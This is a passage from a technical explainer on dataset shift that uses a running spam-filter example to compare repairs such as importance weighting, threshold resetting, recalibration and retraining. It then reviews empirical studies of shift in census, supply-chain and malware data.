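E_Q[loss] = E_P[w(X) × loss]

so in large samples the model with the lowest weighted training loss also has the lowest deployment loss.

Often the weights make no difference. The filter estimates a separate spam rate for each kind of message, and every b message has the same weight, 1.5, so the weighted spam rate for b is (1.5 × 300)/(1.5 × 500), or 60%, the same as before.

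Weights matter when a model is too simple to fit every kind of message at once. Suppose the developers add the link's destination as a feature, which turns the change into a covariate shift, but code the three kinds of message as 0, 1 and 2 and fit a straight line by least squares.

| | True spam rate | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No link (0) | 20% | 18.2% | 15.7% |
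| Well-known site (1) | 40% | 47.3% | 43.5% |
| Unfamiliar site (2) | 80% | 76.4% | 71.3% |

The weighted line is closer than the unweighted line to the true rate for mail with links to well-known sites, which makes up 62.5% of deployment mail, but further from it for the other two kinds. Over all deployment mail, the weighted line's mean squared distance from the true rates is 39% smaller. A model with a separate rate for each kind would fit all three exactly and gain nothing from weights.

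*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the same advice for medical models: reweight if the model is over-constrained, but not if it can represent the true relation and there are enough training data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger result. If some setting of the model's parameters gives the true posterior, then with enough data no method beats ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Its excess loss is at most proportional to

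Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of training examples, and I_P and I_Q (the Fisher information) measure how much a training or deployment example would reveal about the parameters. For a filter with a separate rate for each kind of message, the trace is simply the sum of the kinds' importance weights. In the running example this is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the same as with no shift. With the new mail system, where 95% of deployment messages have a format that only 5% of training messages had, it is 19.05. The shift then makes the filter's estimates much worse, but weighting cannot help, because the problem is a shortage of examples in the new format.

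Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough for this result to apply approximately. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that flexible models can be misspecified too. Scarce data can have a similar effect, because developers then have to smooth or penalise a flexible model, which forces it to compromise as a simple one does. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that Ma and colleagues proved the unweighted fit can be worse than the best available method for a broad class of smooth functions.

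Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights affected deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded with further training if the network could separate the classes perfectly. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the early phase. A developer who reweights a large network should therefore check that the weights have changed its predictions.

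#### Large weights

If a few examples have very large weights, the fit depends mostly on them. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which *FOSSIL* (2025) traces to survey sampling:

n_eff = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the running example, 1,000 training messages have an effective size of 800. Adding the link's destination changes the weights to 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5, which reduces the effective size to 571. With the new mail system, it is 55. For large samples, n_eff is n divided by the average squared weight. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this relation to justify clipping or penalising large weights.

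Another option is to temper the weights by raising each to a power λ between 0 and 1. With the new mail system, taking square roots (λ = 0.5) increases the effective size from 55 to 190. But the new format then makes up only 50% of the weighted data, compared with 95% of the deployment mail.

Real data can require strong tempering. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026) used weights to evaluate models on a broader population of quasars than the one with known redshifts. Keeping the effective sample size at 30% of the test set required a λ of about 0.36.

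The best λ depends on how badly the model fits and how noisy the data are, and the developers know neither in advance. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fit a model at each of several values of λ and average the results, using the data to set each model's share. They prove that if the linear model is correct, their method concentrates on the unweighted fit, and that otherwise it does as well in large samples as the best possible average of the candidates.

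#### Why weighting cannot cure posterior drift

Reweighting leaves b's estimated spam rate at 60%, so the filter still blocks b and its error rate stays at 45%. Tempering the weights or estimating them more accurately would not change this.

The usual check on the repair, measuring the filter's error rate on reweighted training data, would also mislead the developers. It gives 35%, which is ten points too low, because only 40% of b messages in the training data are labeled legitimate. To discover the problem, the developers need deployment labels, or at least the share of each label in deployment.

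### Keeping the ranking and resetting the threshold

If the posterior has changed but the ranking of inputs has not, the old score is still useful. Scott considers an operator who can follow up only a fraction α of deployment cases and wants to find as many positives as possible. The repair has three steps:

1. Fit a score to the labelled training data, as if nothing had changed.
2. Compute the score for a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs.
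3. Set the threshold so that a fraction α of them score above it, choosing at random among ties.

This works because, when the deployment posterior is an increasing function of the training posterior, both rank inputs in the same order and so have the same top α. The operator does not need to know that function, the new label share or the importance weights. The two input distributions can be very different, as long as every deployment input could also have occurred in training. In finite samples, errors in the estimated score near the threshold, or in the estimated threshold itself, can cause the wrong inputs to be flagged.

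In the running example, b still ranks above a. If staff can check 30% of the mail, or 300 of every 1,000 messages, the rule picks those 300 at random from the 750 b messages. Staff then find 140 of the 400 spam messages, or 35%, compared with 30% if they checked messages at random from all the mail. No other rule based on links alone would find more.

The method maximises recall for a given budget, but it does not minimise errors. A flagged b message is legitimate 53.3% of the time. If flagging means blocking, flagging 30% of the mail therefore gives an error rate of 42%, which is worse than flagging nothing. The method does not help the operator choose α or give correct probabilities, and without labels the operator cannot measure the recall achieved.

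If the ranking has changed, the new threshold may be useless or harmful. If the spam rate had moved to 40% for both a and b, flagging b would be no better than flagging messages at random. If the two kinds had swapped rates, b would be the worst choice. Labelling a small sample from the top and bottom of the ranking takes little effort and helps check whether the order still holds.

Sometimes even the old threshold remains correct. Scott gives the example of training labels that are wrong at random with a fixed probability below one half. If the true spam rate for some kind of message is 60% and annotators mislabel a random tenth of messages, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. The rate moves towards one half but never crosses it, so a filter that blocks messages more likely than not to be spam makes the same decisions as it would with correct labels.

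### Matching a known label share

Sometimes the operator knows the share of each label in the deployment data but has no labels for individual cases. Banks, for example, can often estimate what proportion of a loan portfolio will default before they know which borrowers will. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) compares ways of adjusting the old probabilities so that their average matches the known share.

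Scaling multiplies every probability by the same number and caps the result at 100%. In the running example, the old probabilities average 50% over the deployment mail and the true share is 40%, so the multiplier is 0.8. This gives 16% for a and 48% for b.

The label-shift formula multiplies the predicted odds by a factor that depends only on the old and new class shares. Both are 40% here, so the formula leaves the predictions unchanged and their average stays at 50%. The corrected average matches the known share only if the deployment inputs have the mix that label shift implies.

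The correction for factorizable joint shift also multiplies the odds by a single factor, but uses the factor that gives the corrected probabilities the right average. The factor calculated earlier, 0.635, gives about 13.7% for a and 48.8% for b.

Tasche's "parametric" drift allows two adjustments to the log-odds:

new log-odds = s × old log-odds + c

The operator chooses s and c so that the average matches the known share and the AUC implied by the new probabilities equals the AUC in training. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

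The filter's training AUC is 0.708. With 40% spam and b still ranked above a, only spam rates of 0% for a and 53.3% for b would give the same AUC, and the formula can approach these rates but not reach them. Tasche warns that the two conditions may have no solution.

| Method | a | b | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old probabilities | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Label-shift formula | 20% | 60% | 50% |
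| Scaling | 16% | 48% | 40% |
| Factorizable joint shift | 13.7% | 48.8% | 40% |
| Parametric drift (limit) | 0% | 53.3% | 40% |
| True deployment rates | 20% | 46.7% | 40% |

Three different pairs of rates match the known share, but none is the true pair, because the share alone does not determine the two rates. Scaling and factorizable joint shift still put b below one half, so a filter using either would stop blocking b and reach the 40% error rate, while a filter using parametric drift would keep blocking b.

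#### Results on a rating scale

Tasche tests the methods on an artificial score with 17 grades, about as many as the big credit rating agencies use. The share of positive cases is 1% in training and 5% in deployment. The deployment scores are lower on average and more spread out. The last column gives the average square root of the probabilities, which stands in for the formulas that regulators use to set banks' capital.

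| Method | Average probability | Implied AUC | Average square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 1% | 0.80 | 0.084 |
| Scaling, capped at 100% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.132 |
| Label-shift formula | 6% | 0.93 | 0.160 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 5% | 0.93 | 0.142 |
| Parametric drift (logistic) | 5% | 0.80 | 0.192 |

The label-shift formula again gives 6% instead of the target 5%. The other methods match the target but differ on individual cases. Scaling implies that the AUC has risen from 0.80 to 0.95, a large increase given that the score itself has not changed. Parametric drift keeps the AUC at 0.80 and gives an average square root 45% higher than scaling does, so a bank that chose scaling might hold too little capital.

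Tasche prefers methods that preserve the AUC, partly because a change in the label share does not by itself affect the AUC. That makes sense for a cautious lender, but a change in the mix of inputs can affect it. In the original covariate shift, where the old spam rates are still correct, the AUC falls from 0.708 to 0.65. An operator who insisted on keeping it at 0.708 would replace the correct rates of 20% and 60% with wrong ones of 8.3% and 63.9%.

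#### A guarantee that needs no diagnosis

The label share cannot identify the new posterior, but adjusting the predictions to match it can still reduce the average loss. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) prove in *Shift Happens* that each standard loss function has an adjustment guaranteed to do this under any kind of shift, provided that the operator knows the exact label share of the cases being adjusted and the average prediction does not already match it.

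For the Brier score, the basic adjustment shifts every probability by the same amount. Subtracting ten points from the filter's probabilities gives 10% for a and 50% for b, another pair that averages 40%. The Brier score falls from 0.240 to 0.230, compared with 0.227 for the true rates. The reduction is always the square of the gap, here 0.10². Some adjusted values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but Heiser and colleagues also give a version that stays within it and does at least as well.

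With two labels, the right adjustment for log loss multiplies all the odds by one factor. The correction for factorizable joint shift uses the same calculation, so it reduces log loss even when the shift is not factorizable. In the running example, it lowers the filter's excess log loss from 0.027 to about 0.004. The adjustment has to suit the loss, because one designed for log loss can worsen the Brier score, and vice versa.

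Heiser and colleagues also tested what happens when the share is slightly wrong. They took 590 sets of predictions, created four types of shift, and introduced errors of up to eight percentage points in the share. The adjustments sometimes increased the loss, but at every level of shift and error they reduced the Brier score more, on average, than the label-shift formula did. For log loss, they did better in 13 of 15 comparisons.

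### Combining old and new labels

Once the operator has some deployment labels, it has to decide whether to keep using the training labels. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, point out that without an assumption about the shift, training data provide no information about deployment. The safe estimate of a classifier's error therefore uses deployment labels alone. Under an assumption such as covariate shift, the operator can also use the training data to make the estimate more precise. Qiu and colleagues test the assumption by comparing this combined estimate with the safe one.

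The operator can run a simple version of this check on the filter. Labels for 400 randomly chosen deployment examples give a direct estimate of the error rate of 45%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. The reweighted training data give 35%, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. The estimates are more than three standard errors apart, so the operator should not use a method that assumes covariate shift. Qiu and colleagues show that wrongly assuming covariate shift can be especially serious when the datasets only partly overlap, because the combined estimate may then get further from the truth as the data grow.

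#### How much an old label is worth

Cai and Wei calculate the value of old labels under posterior drift when both posteriors are on the same side of one half at every input. The value depends on how clearly the training labels indicate the right side. They measure this by the relative signal exponent γ, which satisfies, for some constant C,

|η_P(x) − ½| ≥ C |η_Q(x) − ½|^γ

Suppose C = 1 and 60% of cases at some input are positive in deployment. If γ = 2, the training rate at that input could be as low as 51%, and it would then take many more training labels than deployment labels to tell that most cases there are positive. If γ is less than 1, the majority class is easier to identify from training labels than from deployment labels wherever the deployment rate is close to 50%.

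Let n_P and n_Q be the numbers of training and deployment labels, d the number of features, and β the smoothness of the deployment posterior, where β = 1 means that it changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. The best possible classifier then does about as well as if it had

n_P^((2β + d)/(2γβ + d)) + n_Q

deployment labels and no training labels. With β = 1, two features and γ = 2, the exponent is 4/6, so a million training labels are worth about ten thousand deployment labels. Doubling them to two million would raise this only to about sixteen thousand. These figures hold only up to constants that the theory does not give, so they are better for comparing situations than for setting a budget.

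In Cai and Wei's simulations, γ is 0.3, and an input with a 51% positive rate in deployment has a 75% positive rate in training. By the same formula, 2,000 training labels are worth roughly 120,000 deployment labels.

Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, show that old labels can help more if the training posterior is also smooth. This makes no difference in the example with γ = 2, because the training posterior would have to be smoother than their model allows. They still assume that both posteriors are on the same side of one half.

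#### When the old labels point the wrong way

The running example violates that assumption because the posterior at b falls from 60% to 46.7%. The theory therefore gives no guarantee here, and combining the labels can do harm.

Cai and Wei's practical classifier looks at the labels of the training and deployment cases nearest to a new input, adding neighbours until there is strong enough evidence that the positive rate is above or below one half. When the two sources disagree, it follows the one with the stronger signal, which is the number of neighbours from that source times the squared distance of their positive rate from one half. If we apply this to b alone, the 500 training messages have a signal of 500 × 0.1² = 5, while a sample of 107 deployment messages, 50 of them spam, has a signal of 0.11. The classifier would go on blocking b until the operator had labelled about 4,500 deployment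 messages with links. If it pooled all the labels instead, about 1,500 deployment labels would be enough.

Discarding the old labels for b is better. The 107 new labels alone would contain a minority of spam, and so lead to the right decision, about three times in four. That sample size was chosen to detect a fall from 60%, which is easier than deciding whether the new rate is above or below one half. The operator would need about 860 labels for a 95% confidence interval that excludes one half. Waiting for them may not be worthwhile, since the wrong decision adds only 6.7 errors per hundred b messages.

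### Prediction sets

A classifier can also indicate uncertainty by giving a set of labels instead of one. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the true label with a stated probability, such as 90%. In the class-conditional version, developers fit a score on part of the training data, then use other labelled examples to find a threshold for each class that at least 90% of the class's members exceed. The set for a new case contains every class whose threshold the case's score exceeds.

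The thresholds can be wrong after a shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* keeps the training score but sets the thresholds with labelled examples from both the training and deployment data, using weights based on how the distribution of inputs within each class has changed. If the weights are correct, each class has at least the stated coverage. Whether the old score gives sensible prediction sets depends partly on the ranking assumption, which only requires the ranking to be preserved across the threshold.

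Tests of the method used simulated three-class data and 1,013 maternal health records with partly artificial labels. The target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Simulation | Health records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined shift, estimated weights | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Covariate shift only, estimated weights | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Deployment labels only | 88.5% | 85.4% |

The simulation had only about 100 deployment labels per class for setting thresholds when there was no shift, and the method that used only these labels produced the largest sets. Both tests used labels constructed to fit the ranking assumption (approximately, for the health records), so results on real data may be less favourable.

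Coverage alone does not make the sets useful. In the running example, 87.5% of deployment spam has a link, so 90% coverage of each class requires giving every message both labels. At 85%, the sets become slightly informative because messages without links get only the label "legitimate", while messages with links still get both.

Under covariate shift alone, the weights are easier to estimate because they do not depend on the class. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) finds that estimating them from the same training inputs that set the threshold works better than using a separate sample. In a simulation with 2,000 of these training inputs and 2,000 deployment inputs, the variance was no higher with weights estimated this way than with the true weights. With four times as many deployment inputs, it was lower. These results are for simple parametric models of the weights.

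### Collecting features, relabelling or retraining

The repairs so far don't change the features, which limits how much they can help. In the running example, the best error rate with links alone is 40%. If the developers record where each link leads and retrain on the old labels, the error rate falls to 32.5%, a larger gain than from any other repair. They need no deployment labels, because the old spam rates for the three kinds of message still hold. Adding education to the employment model worked for the same reason. The developers can do this only if they kept the original messages and can guess which feature is missing.

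Relabelling old data is the right repair when the meaning of a label has changed. Suppose the company decides that unwanted newsletters now count as spam, and 100 of the 200 legitimate b messages in the training data are such newsletters. Relabelling them raises b's spam rate from 60% to 80% without collecting new messages. In an earlier example, scams replacing newsletters also raised b's spam rate to 80%. Relabelling would not help there because the old messages were already labelled correctly, so the developers would need new messages.

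If the instrument is at fault, as with the broken link detector, the operator should repair it before changing the model, because a model retrained on faulty readings would need retraining again after the repair.

Retraining on deployment labels is the most general repair, and the only reliable one when the ranking has changed for unknown reasons, but it is also the most expensive. Heiser and colleagues note that it is impractical when the original data or training system is no longer available, labels don't exist, or the data changes too often. The operator can reduce the cost by labeling mainly the cases where the posterior seems to have changed and checking a small random sample of the rest.

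| Diagnosis | Repair | What the operator needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift, flexible model with plenty of data | Keep the model | Training examples of every common deployment input |
| Covariate shift, model too simple or heavily smoothed | Importance weighting, tempered if n_eff is small | Unlabelled deployment inputs |
| Inputs absent from training | Label examples of them and retrain | New labels for those inputs |
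| Label shift | Label-shift formula | The new label share, known or estimated |
| Posterior drift, ranking preserved, fixed budget for checks | Reset the threshold | Unlabelled deployment inputs |
| Unknown shift, probabilities too high or low on average | Match the label share, using the adjustment for the chosen loss | An accurate label share |
| Posterior drift, same side of one half everywhere | Combine old and new labels | Some deployment labels |
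| Posterior drift that crosses one half or changes the ranking | Retrain, without the old labels where they mislead | Enough deployment labels for the affected inputs |
| Posterior drift caused by a missing feature | Add the feature and retrain on the old labels | The feature's values in both datasets |
| Changed definition of a label | Relabel the old data and retrain | The original inputs and the new definition |
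| Faulty instrument or data processing | Repair the fault | A few cases inspected by hand |

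## Which kind of change has been found in real data

Knowing which kind of change is more common helps an operator decide what to check first when accuracy falls. In census and traffic records, a change in the posterior has accounted for most of the large falls in accuracy. The evidence for other kinds of data is weaker, partly because researchers use the same names for different things.

### Census and traffic records

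Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models in one place or year and tested them in another. Three of their five datasets come from US census surveys and are used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has recently moved house or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict how severe a road accident is and whether a taxi ride takes more than half an hour. For each pair of places or years, they split a gradient-boosted model's fall in accuracy into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to posterior drift. They used the method of Cai and colleagues, which compares error rates on inputs that are common in both the training and test data.

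Among pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, the posterior accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of cases, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. The running example would count towards the 87.2% but not the 70.2%, because the method attributes 8.6 of the filter's 15 points, or 57%, to the posterior.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The paper's introduction gives 80% instead of 87.2%. It also gives 169 as the number of pairs with a large fall in accuracy, but 169 is the number of all possible pairs in the six natural comparisons, and accuracy fell by only 6.4 points in at least one of those pairs. Neither exact percentage corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 169, but both would fit a total of 47 pairs (41 and 33 of them) or a multiple of 47.

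Liu and colleagues also picked seven pairs to show a range of cases.

| Task | Change | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to the posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi rides | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
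| Health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is a check on the method. The researchers created this shift themselves by drawing 80% of the training sample but only 20% of the test sample from people aged 25 or under. Since age is one of the features, the posterior should stay the same, and the method attributes none of the fall to a change in the posterior.

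Posterior drift accounts for most of the fall in performance in all five comparisons between places, but for very little of it in the comparison between years. Liu and colleagues say that input change was prominent only in comparisons over time. The evidence on change over time is limited, because it comes from one task and four years of data.

The type of change also affected how well training accuracy predicted test accuracy. Across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each, the squared correlation between these accuracies was 0.84 for the age example and 0.75 for the comparison between years, but at most 0.51 for the comparisons between places. Choosing the model that does best on training data is therefore less reliable when the model will be used in a new place.

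#### Missing features

Liu and colleagues suspect that posterior drift is common in tabular data because tables leave out many relevant variables. To investigate the fall in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, they trained a separate model for each place on the shared inputs and used a small decision tree to find where the two disagreed. The models disagreed most about college-educated people in jobs such as management, finance, law and teaching. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census. With this input, the fall in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

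The same feature made no significant difference between California and South Dakota. To matter, a feature had to be relevant to the particular change of location, as education was in Cai and colleagues' employment experiments with census data.

The income dataset has only nine features, so the 89% for Puerto Rico applies to those features and not to the two economies in general. An operator whose data has more features should expect a smaller share. The 87.2% covers only cases where accuracy fell a lot. It leaves out the many input changes that do little harm, so it does not mean that posterior drift is more common than input change.

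Shifts between groups within a dataset gave a different result from shifts between places. On older benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group by sex and race, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. The model did almost as well as one trained on the smallest group, which suggests that the posteriors were similar enough for one model to work for both groups.

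#### Later work

An August 2025 version of the paper, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues), extends the tests to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) are still the most common type, and methods designed to be robust to shift do no better than ordinary ones. The same team did both rounds of work, so this is not an independent replication.

Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, found that the loss of accuracy across 15 binary tasks was closely related to the change in the label share. This finding is compatible with any of the diagnoses because of the label-share identity, so it does not by itself show label shift.

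Liu and colleagues, whose own data are all tabular, conjecture that images and text have less posterior drift, because the pixels or words usually contain most of what a person needs to choose the label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise describes input change as dominant in vision and language. The conjecture is plausible and fits the earlier results for satellite images under ordinary training and for Oda's photograph annotators.

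### Predicting posterior change from input change

If large changes in the inputs usually came with large changes in the posterior, an operator could estimate the risk before any labels arrived. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) tested for this link using two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, giving 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one site from the full results at the other and the characteristics of the first site's participants, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They then compared the prediction with the actual result.

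Prediction intervals that assumed covariate shift were designed to contain the result 95% of the time but did so less often, and sometimes less often than intervals that assumed no shift. Adjusting for the participants' characteristics did not necessarily bring the estimate closer to the truth. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

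They then measured both changes in standard deviations. For a label with two values, their measures are

posterior shift = |π_Q − E_Q[η_P]| / √E_P[η_P(1 − η_P)]

input shift = √(average over features of [(new mean − old mean) / old standard deviation]²)

In the running example, the posterior shift is 0.10/0.447, or 0.22. The share of messages with links (b) rises by 0.25 and has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the input shift is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Each change moves the spam share by ten percentage points, but on this scale the input shift is more than twice as large.

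In the replication projects, the input shift was larger than the posterior shift for most pairs of sites, and pairs with a large input shift tended to have a large posterior shift too. Jin and colleagues suggest treating the signed ratio of posterior shift to input shift as roughly normal, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. Under that approximation, the posterior shift would exceed the input shift for about 18% of pairs.

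This gives an operator a range for the label share. If the posterior shift in the filter's mail is at most 0.5, the spam share can differ from the 50% expected under covariate shift by at most 0.5 × 0.447, or about 22 points. The resulting range of 28% to 72% is wide but contains the true 40%. In the replication data, intervals based on this idea contained the target results as often as intended and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

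#### Comparing the results with those for tables

These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that the posterior mattered more. Much of the conflict comes from how the shifts were measured. Dividing by standard deviations removes the influence of how strongly the features predict the outcome. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy, which includes that influence. For example, age and income may be weak predictors of how a person responds to a psychology experiment, so even a large change in them would barely affect the result.

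#### Whether the finding carries over to classification

The formulas also apply to classification, because the outcome can be a yes-or-no label, but there is less reason to expect the same pattern in the results. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these replications, where experimenters try to keep everything the same and differences arise by accident. When scams replaced newsletters in the filter's mail, the input shift was zero but the posterior shift was 0.22.

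Their theoretical explanation also relies on the random assignment used in experiments. They imagine dividing the population into many small groups, some defined by unrecorded characteristics, and randomly making each group more or less common. This changes recorded and unrecorded characteristics by similar amounts. In an experiment, however, random assignment to a treatment causes some of the variation in outcomes, and the probability of each treatment does not change. That makes the posterior shift smaller relative to the total variation.

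An ordinary classification label has no randomised part. Without one, their formula gives the two shifts the same typical size, and with many uncorrelated features the posterior shift would exceed the input shift about a third of the time. An operator can reasonably buy labels in response to a large input shift, but can't reasonably take a small one as evidence that the posterior is stable.

### Supply-chain predictions during COVID-19

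Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks based on supply-chain records, such as predicting an order's payment terms. Five of the tasks concern the same sales documents. Lee trained gradient-boosted models on records from before February 2020, then used records from February to July 2020 to set the thresholds for prediction sets that were supposed to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. Lee tested the sets on later records.

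| Task | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Delivery terms | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Tests for input change flagged a change on all eight tasks, but their readings were almost uncorrelated with how much coverage fell (correlations of at most 0.19).

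The inputs changed for all three tasks that failed, but the data do not establish that the relation between inputs and labels changed too. For shipping condition and sales group, the most important feature was the sales document number. New documents get new numbers, and only 2% of all the numbers appeared in both the training and test periods.

A filter given message numbers could fail in the same way. Suppose the last few training messages come from a spam campaign, and a decision tree learns that high numbers mean spam. Every new message has a higher number, so the filter blocks them all. If 40% of the mail is still spam, its error rate is 60%, even though the spam rates for messages with and without links haven't changed.

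Document numbers also make the posteriors almost impossible to compare, because a domain classifier could use them to tell the periods apart with over 99.9% accuracy. In a pool drawn equally from each period, the remaining uncertainty about which period an example came from is then at most 0.008 nats. The posterior information cannot exceed this bound, however much the labels changed.

Lee's own explanation concerns the models. Coverage tended to fall most when one feature accounted for a large share of the model's predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across these eight tasks and 0.85 across 16 tasks that included other kinds of data. This may help identify fragile models before deployment, but it does not show whether the posterior changed.

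The pandemic's role is also less clear than the dates suggest, because both columns of the table cover months after it began. Lee ran a comparison using only 2018 and 2019 data, and the falls were 6 to 143 times smaller, so something unusual seems to have happened in 2020. However, the models in that comparison also had a different training period.

Retraining every quarter improved coverage for shipping condition by 18.9 points, but the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Even a significant improvement would not show which kind of change occurred, because recent labels help with both unfamiliar inputs and a changed posterior. A better test would remove the document numbers, find customers and products that appear in both periods, and check whether similar orders still have the same payment terms.

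### Malware detection

Malware detectors get worse quickly, and security researchers usually call the cause concept drift, regardless of what has changed. *DRMD* (2025) uses the term for any growing difference between training and test data and cites Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call that dataset shift. *ADAPT* (2025) treats the two terms as synonyms, although it also defines covariate, label and concept shift separately.

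There are practical reasons not to separate the two kinds of change. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that true labels usually arrive late. *DRMD* cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand. A precise diagnosis may also seem to add little if the classifier will be retrained on recent samples anyway.

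#### How evasion changes the posterior

Malware writers try to make their programs look harmless, which changes P(X|Y=1), the mix of inputs among malicious programs. Spammers can do the same. For example, they might replace the links with a phone number in half of the spam that has links, while legitimate mail stays the same.

| | Spam | Legitimate | Spam rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a (no link) | 250 | 400 | 38.5% |
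| b (link) | 150 | 200 | 42.9% |

Spam still makes up 40% of mail, but the spam rate has risen from 20% to 38.5% for a and fallen from 60% to 42.9% for b. If the label share and the mix of inputs in legitimate mail do not change, Bayes' rule implies that the odds of spam at each input change in proportion to the share of spam that has that input. That share rises from 25% to 62.5% for a, so the odds rise by a factor of 2.5. It falls from 75% to 37.5% for b, so the odds halve.

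The filter's error rate has risen from 30% to 45%, but a monitor that averages the filter's scores would show an improvement, because the new mix of inputs would contain only 34% spam at the old spam rates.

How a new malware family changes the data depends on what its programs look like. If they look like older malware, the inputs may change while the posterior probability of malware stays close to 100%. If they look like ordinary apps, the posterior rises for those inputs. If their features are entirely new, there is no old posterior to compare with.

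#### Why researchers disagree

*ADAPT* says that P(Y|X) is mainly what changes as malware evolves, but *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) considers only shifts that leave P(Y|X) unchanged. Either view can be reasonable, depending on the features. If X is a program's complete code and the definition of malware is fixed, the label may be certain and permanent. But the probability of malware given only the permissions a program requests can change whenever attackers or ordinary developers change their habits. Detectors use features somewhere between these extremes.

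*FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) makes a different distinction for the task of assigning Windows malware to families. It calls the appearance of a new family "label drift" and a change within a known family "covariate drift". A new family is not label shift in the usual sense, because the training data contain no examples of that class. A change within a family is a change in P(X|Y), which may also change P(Y|X).

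The system flags a program that is further from the centre of its nearest known group than any of that group's training members. It then learns new families from a few labelled examples, with an average F1 score of 0.85, rising to 0.94 after full retraining. This is useful for new families, but a distance-based method cannot detect that a familiar-looking program now has a different label.

#### Twelve years of Android apps

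For *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They recorded each app's code and permissions, its behaviour when run, and the structure of its function calls. The table shows the average results of one gradient-boosted detector that used only the code and permissions.

| Test data | F1 | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same period as training | 91.6% | 98.4% |
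| Somewhat later | 40.3% | 82.3% |
| Much later | 35.7% | 84.0% |

F1 falls by more than half, but the AUC of 84% means the detector still ranks most malware above most ordinary apps. Part of the problem may therefore be the threshold or the share of malware. F1 depends on the label share even if a detector flags the same proportion of each class as before, which is why the spam filter's F1 falls from 67% to 32% in the label shift example. The fall in AUC does not prove posterior drift either, since covariate shift can also lower AUC.

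Kamol and colleagues chose the code and permission features using only training data from 2013, to avoid giving the detector information from the future. That is a fair test of an old detector, but two apps that differ only in a later Android feature can have identical feature values. A change in how common each kind of app is would then appear as a change in the posterior.

The labels come from antivirus programs. An app counts as malware if at least four flag it and as benign if none does. The researchers discarded apps with one to three flags. If antivirus companies take time to recognise new malware, recent labels may mean something slightly different from old ones. Kamol and colleagues released the raw counts, so others can test different thresholds.

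*CITADEL* (2025) notes that malware drift can affect P(X), P(Y|X) or both, but models it as a single change in the joint distribution. Malware research therefore provides strong evidence that detectors get worse with time, but much weaker evidence about how much of the loss comes from each kind of change. The Android data contain labels and the same features for every year, so researchers could compare the two directly. They could take neighbouring years, where the feature distributions should overlap most, and check whether apps with similar features have become more or less likely to be malware.

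### What to expect in a new case

| Study | Features | Overlap | Measure |
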